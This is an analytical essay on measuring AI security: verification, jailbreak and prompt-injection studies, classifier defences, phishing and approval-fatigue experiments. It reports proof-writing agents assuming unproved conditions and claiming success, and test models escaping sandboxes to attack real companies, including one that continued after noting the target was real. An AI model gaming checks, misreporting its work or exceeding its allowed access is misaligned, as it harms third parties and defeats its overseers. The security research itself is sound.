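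Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He adds that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about starting conditions to prove much about an AI system in the real world. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that a proof about biological harm would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes verified software but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety, partly because developers who limited themselves to it couldn't compete.

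Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the world model needs only enough detail for the specification at hand, and that where engineers are unsure, it should allow for more outcomes than will really occur. Suppose an AI system controls a heated tank that must stay below 90 degrees. The model needn't predict the temperature exactly, as long as it gives a range that certainly contains it. If the range is five degrees either way, the system must aim for below 85. The proof still holds, but the tank may have to run cooler than it would with a more precise model.

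That answer works well for tanks, because engineers know how far off their predictions can be, but it works much less well for biology. If nobody knows which unfamiliar DNA sequences are dangerous, a cautious model has to treat them all as possibly dangerous, and a system constrained by it can't make anything new.

In a reply to Dickson's post, Omohundro agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but expects far more powerful adversaries within a decade, along with AI systems that are much better at mathematics. Stronger adversaries would make proofs more desirable but no easier to produce. AI systems that are better at mathematics would help with finding proofs, but they wouldn't supply the missing measurements of the physical world, which were central to Dickson's objection.

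### ARIA's change of plan

Dalrymple could try his ideas as the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that enforces such guarantees.

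ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. Dalrymple cancelled the phase that would have trained specialised AI systems for the work. He said in the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems, saying that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

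None of these reasons is that modelling the physical world proved impossible, so the change doesn't settle the argument with Dickson, but a major public test of the idea won't take place as planned. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, where specifications are easier to write. By December 2026, it was funding eight projects with £22 million. Their targets include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. Under the call's terms, an independent red team with full access attacks each team's work in every eight-week cycle.

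ARIA argues that if engineers specify everything a program may do and prove that it does nothing else, attackers will have no vulnerabilities left to find. It limits this claim to attacks that work purely by sending data to software, which excludes phishing, bad configuration, compromised suppliers and physical leaks. ARIA estimates that attacks of the kind it covers account for only 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would not prevent most of the losses.

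### AI systems that write the proofs

The programme is counting on AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and the early results support this. The first three rows of the table come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which gave off-the-shelf language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The other two come from *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small, seven-billion-parameter model on existing seL4 proofs.

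| Task | What the model received | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in Dafny | A formal specification | 82% |
| Programs in Rust, checked with Verus | A formal specification | 44% |
| Programs in Lean | A formal specification | 27% |
| 660 theorems from seL4 | The theorem, with relevant definitions and lemmas | 51.67% |
| 451 theorems from three other security projects | The theorem, with relevant definitions and lemmas | 53.88% |

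GPT-4 achieved the best earlier result on seL4, 27.06%, on a different selection of theorems. Zhang and colleagues kept the test proofs out of the training data, but the model still had a lot of help from experts, who had already divided the kernel's correctness into manageable theorems and proved the lemmas each one needs. Without such help, the models in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) failed on a seL4 theorem that a person had proved in three steps, even after several attempts to correct their errors.

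Newer agents have done much more. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes supervising agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as they wrote security software, including encryption routines and a secure messaging client. An automatic prover checked 49,280 conditions. For one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, Philipp spent about six hours supervising, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. That is a fortyfold reduction in time, or about twentyfold including review and preparing the agents' instructions.

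Philipp warns that this single comparison is only illustrative. "Verified" also means less here than for seL4. Only a few basic routines in the agents' code have proofs of full correctness. For the newer encryption schemes and all the communication protocols, the proofs show that the program won't fail in certain ways, such as by reading outside its memory, but not that it computes the right answer.

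### Saying what to prove

The agents' mistakes show why that difference matters. In FrodoKEM, one routine packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof succeeded, and the output matched the official test values for the smallest version. Only the test values for the larger versions revealed the mistake.

In another program, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for deriving encryption keys. Again every proof passed, and the program completed its opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used independent program, but the first encrypted message failed. If the same agent had written both ends of the connection with the same mistake, the messages would have gone through. Philipp similarly argues that an agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same wrong assumption into each.

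Agents also found ways around the proofs. When one couldn't prove some conditions, it inserted a command that tells the prover to assume they are true, then reported success. Philipp caught this on review and banned the command for that purpose. The agent later began marking sections of code as exempt from proof. Banning all exemptions wasn't practical because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, needs them. So a person still has to check what the agent chose to prove, however reliable the prover is.

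Ammann writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, her letter promoting ARIA's call, that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) divides this difficulty into two gaps. A requirement gap exists when the written requirements omit something people want, such as a database keeping any value a user stores. A model gap exists when the conditions of the check differ from those in use, for example because the test values are all predictable. The paper argues that in a changing world nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed.

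Engineers can at least search for gaps in a specification. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents that build verified checkers for the output of untrusted software. People and independent reviewers checked every specification and found defects, some of them in the published standards behind the specifications. The paper also describes a tool that automatically makes small changes to a correct program and looks for a version that fails the ordinary tests but still satisfies the specification. Each such version reveals a requirement missing from the specification. The tool can't find a missing requirement that the tests don't check either, so before 2017 it would probably have missed the rule against installing a Wi-Fi key twice.

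## Experiments that measure what an attack costs

A proof covers only what somebody thought to specify, so developers also pay people to attack their systems. This red teaming measures the effort of an attack in hours, dollars and attempts, but it can only establish an upper limit on the effort needed. If a tester breaks into a system in seven hours, an attacker with the same skill and access needs at most about seven hours. A tester who gives up after seven hours hasn't established a minimum, because somebody with a better idea may still get in after ten minutes.

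Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, set out the general argument in 2016 in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*. Breaking into a system proves that it is insecure, but no test can prove that a system is secure. Security advice has the same problem. Suppose an expert tells a company that it must change its passwords every month to be secure. If the company ignores him and suffers no break-in, he can still say that it has been lucky so far. Defences therefore tend to accumulate, because a new attack can show that a measure is needed but no observation can show that an old one is useless.

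The proofs in earlier sections avoid this problem by replacing the word "secure" with an exact property. Experimenters can also avoid it by measuring how often a specified kind of attack succeeds and what it costs.

### What a thousand failed attempts show

Failed attempts let testers put an upper limit on how often an attack works. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)^1000. This is about 5% when p is 0.3%, so after 1,000 failures testers can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.3%. But that limit applies only to the kind of attempt they made, and an attacker can use another kind.

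FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, has used a large set of such attempts to put prices on jailbreaks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, which an attacker can combine in more than 100 million ways. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four leading models, and another 500 that one experienced red-teamer had assembled. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on many forbidden requests. The study counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 test requests in any one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

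| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 combinations chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit on the cost of a random search, assuming the collection contains a universal jailbreak for these models at all. The limit is weaker than it looks because a success rate of 0.3% among 100 million combinations would still mean 300,000 working jailbreaks, and a skilled attacker doesn't pick at random. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, random search needed about 56 attempts per jailbreak, while the expert needed about two. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations worked, compared with 6% of the random ones.

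The expert's 500 failures on each of the two stronger models are more reassuring, but the expert chose the combinations in advance, without tailoring them to any model, and the test left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. FAR.AI warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the result is "not a certificate of safety". The prices are also based on an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a newcomer would pay.

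### The arithmetic of trying again

A low success rate means little if the attacker can keep trying. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Attempts | Chance of success if each attempt has a 1% chance | If each attempt has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

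If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, cutting an attacker off after ten attempts protects about as well as making the model ten times harder to fool and allowing a hundred. Limiting attempts is probably much easier for many providers, but it works only if the provider notices the failed attempts and new accounts are hard to get. An attacker with ten accounts and ten attempts on each is back to a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit per account also doesn't help much against prompt injection by email, because the attacker can send one message to a hundred people and, at 1%, expect to fool one person's agent.

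Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed against half of a company's agents and none succeed against the other half. The average success rate is 1%, but even unlimited attempts will break only half of the agents. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, will do better than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

Two public competitions provide data on real attempts. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the first in March and April 2025 with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people to make agents break their own rules, for example by showing one patient another's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29, and all 22 models failed repeatedly. The prizes came to $171,800, which is less than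 $3 per successful attack, although prize money is a poor measure of the value of the participants' time. Instructions hidden in data that the agent read worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly to the agent.

The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them on 19 models. One attempt made the model break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts did so in nearly all scenarios for most models. This roughly fits the formula, under which a 20% chance per attempt becomes 89% after ten. An attacker starting from nothing would do worse, because these attacks had already worked at least once. But many of them worked on models other than the one they were written for, so an attacker who puts in the effort to find one can use it against many victims.

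In the second competition, participants also had to hide the attack from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 138 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and eight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

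Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, which a stranger sending an email usually can't do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-message attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

### Attackers who study the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and revises the attack in response to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran such attacks on twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. These defences add instructions to the model's prompt, retrain the model, put a detector around it, or hide a secret test from the attacker. The attackers were automated programs and more than 500 participants in an online contest.

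Most of the twelve defences failed over 90% of the time, though most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% with the standard attacks to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four detectors, still let through 71% of attacks. MELON, a defence that relies partly on the attacker not knowing how it works, failed 76% of the time against an attacker without that knowledge and 95% against one with it, so secrecy helped only a little.

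On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively broke every one. This difference affects the cost of an attack because human skill is harder to buy in large amounts than computing.

The study gives strong evidence that these defences can't support a guarantee, but little evidence of what breaking them costs. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attacks ample computing, and they write that they weren't trying to measure difficulty. They also argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. That is the right standard for a guarantee like cryptography's, but it is too strict for a defender who only wants to make attacks unprofitable. A day on a cluster may cost more than a thief would earn from one stolen mailbox. Nasr and colleagues partly accept this, since they still recommend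 detectors to stop unsophisticated attackers. None of the twelve defences they tested was a CaMeL-style design.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of an attempt to make jailbreaks harder. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules called a "constitution".

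In early 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break the first version, with rewards of up to $15,000. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Four got harmful answers to all eight test questions, but only one found a fully universal jailbreak. The protection added 23% to the computing bill and refused 0.38% of ordinary requests.

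*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. The old design checked the question and the answer separately, which testers learned to exploit, so the new one checks each answer together with its question. Paid testers attacked several versions. In the table, a breach is serious if one attack got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

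| Version | Attempts | Serious breaches | Attempts per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| Answer read together with question | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| The same, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |

Testers found seven serious breaches in 795,000 attempts on the two newer versions, compared with about 15 expected at the earlier design's rate. A drop of that size is unlikely to be luck, though Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards for the last test.

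The times are harder to interpret. Testers found four jailbreaks that got the earlier design to answer all eight questions in at least half the normal detail. They reported that each took 27 hours on average. They found one such jailbreak for the second version, after 100 hours. Serious breaches of the third version took 33 hours on average. No paid tester got it to answer all eight questions in nearly full detail, but experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

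Testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of testing the final version. This is weak evidence of improvement over 2025, when testers found one in 3,700 hours, because at an average of one every 3,700 hours they would find none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time. The breach rate is better evidence, and Cunningham and colleagues report that it was lower for the final version than for any other they tested.

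The savings for the defender are much clearer. The final version refuses one ordinary request in 2,000 and costs a fortieth as much to run as the second version, which cost about 50% more than the earlier design. If the earlier design's overhead was still 23%, the final version's would be roughly 1%. Most of the saving comes from checking everything with signals the main model has already computed, which takes very little extra compute, and sending only suspicious conversations to a more expensive classifier. The defender's cost fell sharply while the attacker's apparently rose, which is unusual among the defences in earlier sections. All the figures come from Anthropic's researchers, who have an interest in the result.

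### Hours of expert work

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found one in every system they tested. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts needed ten minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

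That is a large gain, but it comes from comparing just one pair of systems. Ten minutes was enough for the earlier system only because someone had already published a weakness in it, while the later one required a new jailbreak.

Other times from the same team are similar to the higher figure. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, gives a time of about five hours for biological requests on one model. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reports that the team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Hacking tips may be an easier target than a universal jailbreak, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. They do suggest that safeguards against hacking, which used to be weaker, now take an expert hours rather than minutes to break on at least one leading model. They give no sign that the time has kept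 growing since the first big increase.

AISI found much less progress elsewhere. Its experts usually needed far less time to get the same model to comply with harmful requests outside biology. Basic jailbreaks available online still worked on some recent systems. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were among the easiest to break, because users can undo the training that makes a model refuse and turn off any separate filter.

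Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the most capable models can keep most of their ability when jailbroken. Hours of work are therefore a weaker deterrent than they would be if a jailbreak also ruined the model's answers.

### Which side gains from more computing

OpenAI is betting that computing power will favour the defender. ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for its user. To find prompt injections before outsiders do, OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent, rewarding it when an attack worked. The attacking model can test an attack in a simulator and revise it several times based on the agent's simulated response before choosing a final version. It can also read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders.

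The attacking model found some strategies that had not come up in OpenAI's tests with people or in outside reports. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent sent her resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

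OpenAI probably has more computing power than nearly anyone who would attack Atlas, and it certainly has better access to the agent. But its announcement doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much more an attack now costs. OpenAI expects its attacking model to improve as language models in general improve, but attackers' tools built on those models would improve too.

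Having the defending model reason for longer has had mixed results. In the 2025 competition, step-by-step reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant to attacks, but longer reasoning made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini. More capable models weren't reliably more resistant either. When AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from that competition, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

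AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort a company puts into building and testing defences. Anthropic's results with classifiers support this view, since a small amount of computing used only for protection improved it greatly. So far, extra computing has helped attackers and defenders much more when they used it directly for attack or defence than when it only made the model more capable. Neither side has shown an advantage close to the one a longer key gives a cryptographer.

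### Who pays more than before

The cost of an attack has risen most for people seeking help with biological weapons from one of the best-defended models. In AISI's comparison, the expert time needed rose from about $33 to at least $1,400, at an illustrative rate of $200 an hour. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. That is enough to stop many people who act on impulse or lack the skill, but it would hardly deter a state or a group prepared to spend months building a weapon.

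An attacker who can choose between models can pick the one that is cheapest to jailbreak. Timm and colleagues estimate that a universal jailbreak for hacking cost about $24 to find on Grok 4.5 in July 2026, so Claude Fable 5's resistance to jailbreaks doesn't stop a criminal whose task Grok can do. A single company's progress can also be uneven across fields. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields the combinations worked at least about as often on the newer model.

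There is no good evidence of a trend for prompt injection. Slightly more than 3% of attempts succeeded in each of the two competitions, but the competitions used different tasks, models and definitions of success. The second competition does show that the number of attempts an attacker needs depends heavily on the model, since attempts succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5.

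Most security gains whose duration can be measured have been short-lived. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences in 2025, several of which had appeared that same year. In November 2025, about six months after Anthropic first deployed its classifiers, Davies and colleagues beat them and a similar OpenAI classifier with an automated attack they had spent months developing. They advise providers to look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as checking each one. Repeated warnings would probably get an ordinary account banned, which limits the number of attempts.

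The strongest current models and their immediate predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, have withstood FAR.AI's ready-made attacks. But the tests excluded the kind of adaptive attack that defeated the earlier classifiers, so they can't show how long this resistance will last.

Even a safeguard that nobody breaks loses much of its value once an unprotected model can do the same work. AISI estimates that the best open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and describes that gap as time for governments and companies to prepare.

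## Studies of human error and deception

An attacker who can't spend hours on a well-defended model can try to fool the people around it instead. Microsoft's red team gave human error as one reason the work of securing AI systems never ends. Large experiments on phishing (sending deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malware) have measured how fallible people are. Whether this makes a system insecure depends on what one person's mistake lets the attacker do. Human fallibility is therefore not enough to support the blunter argument that no system can be secure.

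### Eight fake emails each

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a study in which a company with more than 56,000 employees sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 of them, chosen at random, between July 2019 and October 2020. The employees knew that the company sometimes ran such exercises, but not that they were taking part in a study. They clicked on 5.7% of the emails. 32% of the employees clicked at least once, and 25% did something potentially harmful, such as entering a password on a fake website.

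A third of the employees saw a short warning above each fake email, another third saw a longer warning that gave reasons, and the rest saw none. Employees who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for the short warning and 1,289 for the longer one. Both warnings reduced clicks by about two thirds, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. However, the company put these warnings only on its own fake emails. In normal use they would also appear on harmless emails, and employees might learn to ignore them.

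Employees clicked on about 10% of the emails without a warning and about 3.3% with the longer warning. If employees decide independently, the longer warning reduces the chance of at least one click from 65% to 28% when an attacker emails ten people, but only from nearly 100% to 96% when the attacker emails a hundred. So warnings are useful against an attack on a few people, but they can't protect a large company if a single click is enough for the attack to succeed.

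Having many employees also helps the defender, because reports from some of them can reveal an attack even if most never report anything. The company gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and about a tenth of the reports on the study's fake phishing emails arrived within five minutes. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker targets 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them will report the email, and the first report will probably arrive within five minutes. In the last five months of the study, employees' reports pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns totaling 28,830 emails. An automatic filter sorted most of the reports, leaving the IT department about 1.5 reports a day to check.

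### What training achieved

Half of the employees in the study saw a training page whenever they fell for a fake email. They went on to click more often than the other half, 3,593 times against 3,087, and took 27% more harmful actions. In a questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, so false confidence may explain the result. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, and the training was voluntary, so the study doesn't show that all training backfires.

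A larger trial found that training had a small benefit. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system, during 2023. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to none, and sent everyone a fake phishing email in each of eight months. Employees who clicked saw their group's training page, or an error message if their group got no training. Averaged over the ten emails used in the study, trained employees clicked about 12% of the time and untrained ones just under 14%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points.

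The wording of the email mattered far more. A request to reset an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while a notice about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. An attacker can switch between them with almost no effort. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Employees who had recently taken the hospital's required annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

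Part of the explanation is that employees hardly looked at the training. More than half of the visits to a training page lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. In a typical month, the 90% who hadn't clicked received no training. Among employees given interactive exercises, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of clicking later. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish an exercise, although Ho and colleagues found no such reduction among people who completed the plain text version.

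The two studies differ on whether training helps slightly or does harm, but neither found an effect large enough to rely on. Ho and colleagues also cite a smaller follow-up by Lain's team, in which training worked no better than an email warning that anyone who failed again would face consequences. The useful part of training may just be the reminder that phishing exists.

A company isn't necessarily insecure because its employees click on phishing links. A physical security key, for example, logs its owner in only to the website where she registered it, so an employee fooled by a fake login page has no usable login to give away. The key is designed to protect the account even if the person is fooled, like the agent designs that assume the model will obey the attacker. But it can't stop a caller from persuading her to transfer the money herself.

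### AI systems that persuade people

AI seems most likely to help an attacker with persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Oxford and AISI, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The table shows how far their opinions moved compared with those of people who chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

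| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI system and studied what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders in these experiments beat the AI average by more than chance would explain.

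The AI system's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI system produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers restricted it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, but a fraudster would have no reason to impose those limits.

In the last experiment, the AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. Persuading people to give money is closer to fraud than changing their opinions is, but the charity was genuine and the participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a real target can ignore the message. The experiments suggest that AI would be effective at fraud, but they did not test this. It is easier to predict that AI would lower the cost of fraud, because software can hold thousands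 of conversations at a time and a person can hold only a few.

### People who approve an agent's actions

Many agents ask the user for approval before doing anything risky, which makes the user a safeguard. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier figure of 93% from the company. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

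Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do programming work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

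The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, who may be more careful. Anthropic was also promoting a replacement for the approval requests, a classifier that checks each action automatically. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the total only to 943.

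Users also avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them switched off. Almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and many of those rules approve almost any command.

Users pay more attention to some forms of confirmation than others. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. They may often do so because they want something else rather than because the plan looks dangerous, but they have at least read it. A plan also requires only one decision about a task the user understands, instead of fifty about individual commands. What the user approves matters too, since Dongol's formal result showed that permission to send an exact message protects the user better than permission to use the email tool once.

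Asking users less often should also help. The phishing warnings worked when they appeared only on suspicious emails, and adding reasons to them made little difference. An automatic check can similarly show users only doubtful actions, but the check can fail. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with invented malicious actions, the classifier missed 12% of them before improvements and 7% afterwards. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. The testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, which suggests that this advice will work only if users review such changes much more carefully than ordinary requests.

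### Tests left connected to the internet

The people who run AI systems make mistakes too. Irregular, a security company, builds simulated networks in which AI developers test how well their models can hack. Between July and September 2026, it emerged that models from several developers had left these simulations and entered real organisations' systems. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google later confirmed three cases involving its Gemini model.

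Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its model, Claude, had to find a secret hidden on another machine in a simulated network. The prompt said there was no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one test, Irregular had also given a fictional company a name that matched a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional company and attacked the real one, where it collected login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, Claude noted in its written reasoning that the system was real but continued the attack.

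In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Gemini guessed a password at a company that shared a fictional company's name, and elsewhere used login details it found in public online repositories. In ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google says Gemini stopped each time before doing further damage.

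No network block enforced the rule against internet access, which existed only as a sentence in a prompt. A simple automatic test before each run could have revealed that the machines were online. Anthropic lists other measures that would have helped, including live monitoring and a clear statement of which systems the model was allowed to attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also recommends rechecking fictional names before every run, because people keep registering new web addresses.

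Monitoring for such incidents was difficult. Irregular says they happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs were also full of attacks the models were supposed to make, so ordinary alarms would have gone off constantly. Anthropic began its review in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By then, Anthropic's earliest known incidents were about three months old. The two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

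That review covered 141,006 runs but missed an incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found it in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The incident involved another operator error. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it from stopping. After several more attempts to give up, it found a way onto the internet and took control of a stranger's machine.

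These cases support Microsoft's point that somebody will eventually misconfigure a system, but they don't show that such a mistake has to be enough to cause a break-in. Suppose a test has two barriers, and staff set up each one wrongly 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, both barriers fail in one test out of 10,000. Anthropic and Irregular didn't have that protection, because both believed that the machines were offline and neither checked. The total number of break-ins remains unclear, since The Record notes that Irregular didn't give one.

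Better configuration also has limits. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Irregular expects that careful use of existing safeguards would prevent most incidents like its own, but warns that this may stop being true as models become more capable.

### Is a model like a gullible employee?

OpenAI's post on its Atlas browser compares prompt injection to scams, which nobody expects to eliminate. The comparison is encouraging in one way, because companies have always employed people who can be deceived, and they can limit the resulting losses. Suppose an accounts clerk can make up to five payments a day, of at most £1,000 each. A colleague must approve anything larger, and an auditor checks the records every evening. A fraudster who deceives the clerk can take at most £5,000 before the audit. The company can calculate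 that limit without knowing how gullible the clerk is. The same rules can apply to an AI agent, and software can enforce them more strictly than a manager can.

Separating duties works less well with models than with people. If a fake invoice has a 10% chance of fooling each of two clerks independently, it has a 1% chance of fooling both. If the second clerk is a copy of the first, whatever fools one will probably fool the other, so the chance stays close to 10%. Using another company's model may not be enough, because attacks written for one model in the 2025 competition often worked on others. Irregular's unlucky company name also misled models from several developers, though only in a small fraction of runs. People share weaknesses too, as the vacation email showed. The second check should therefore work in a different way, such as by comparing the account number with one the supplier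 gave earlier.

An attacker can also practise on a model. Someone who sends a clerk a hundred fake invoices will probably make her suspicious, and she may warn her colleagues. With a model, the attacker can often open an account, try a hundred versions in private and send the victim only the one that worked. Account bans can limit this, but not if the attacker has downloaded the model.

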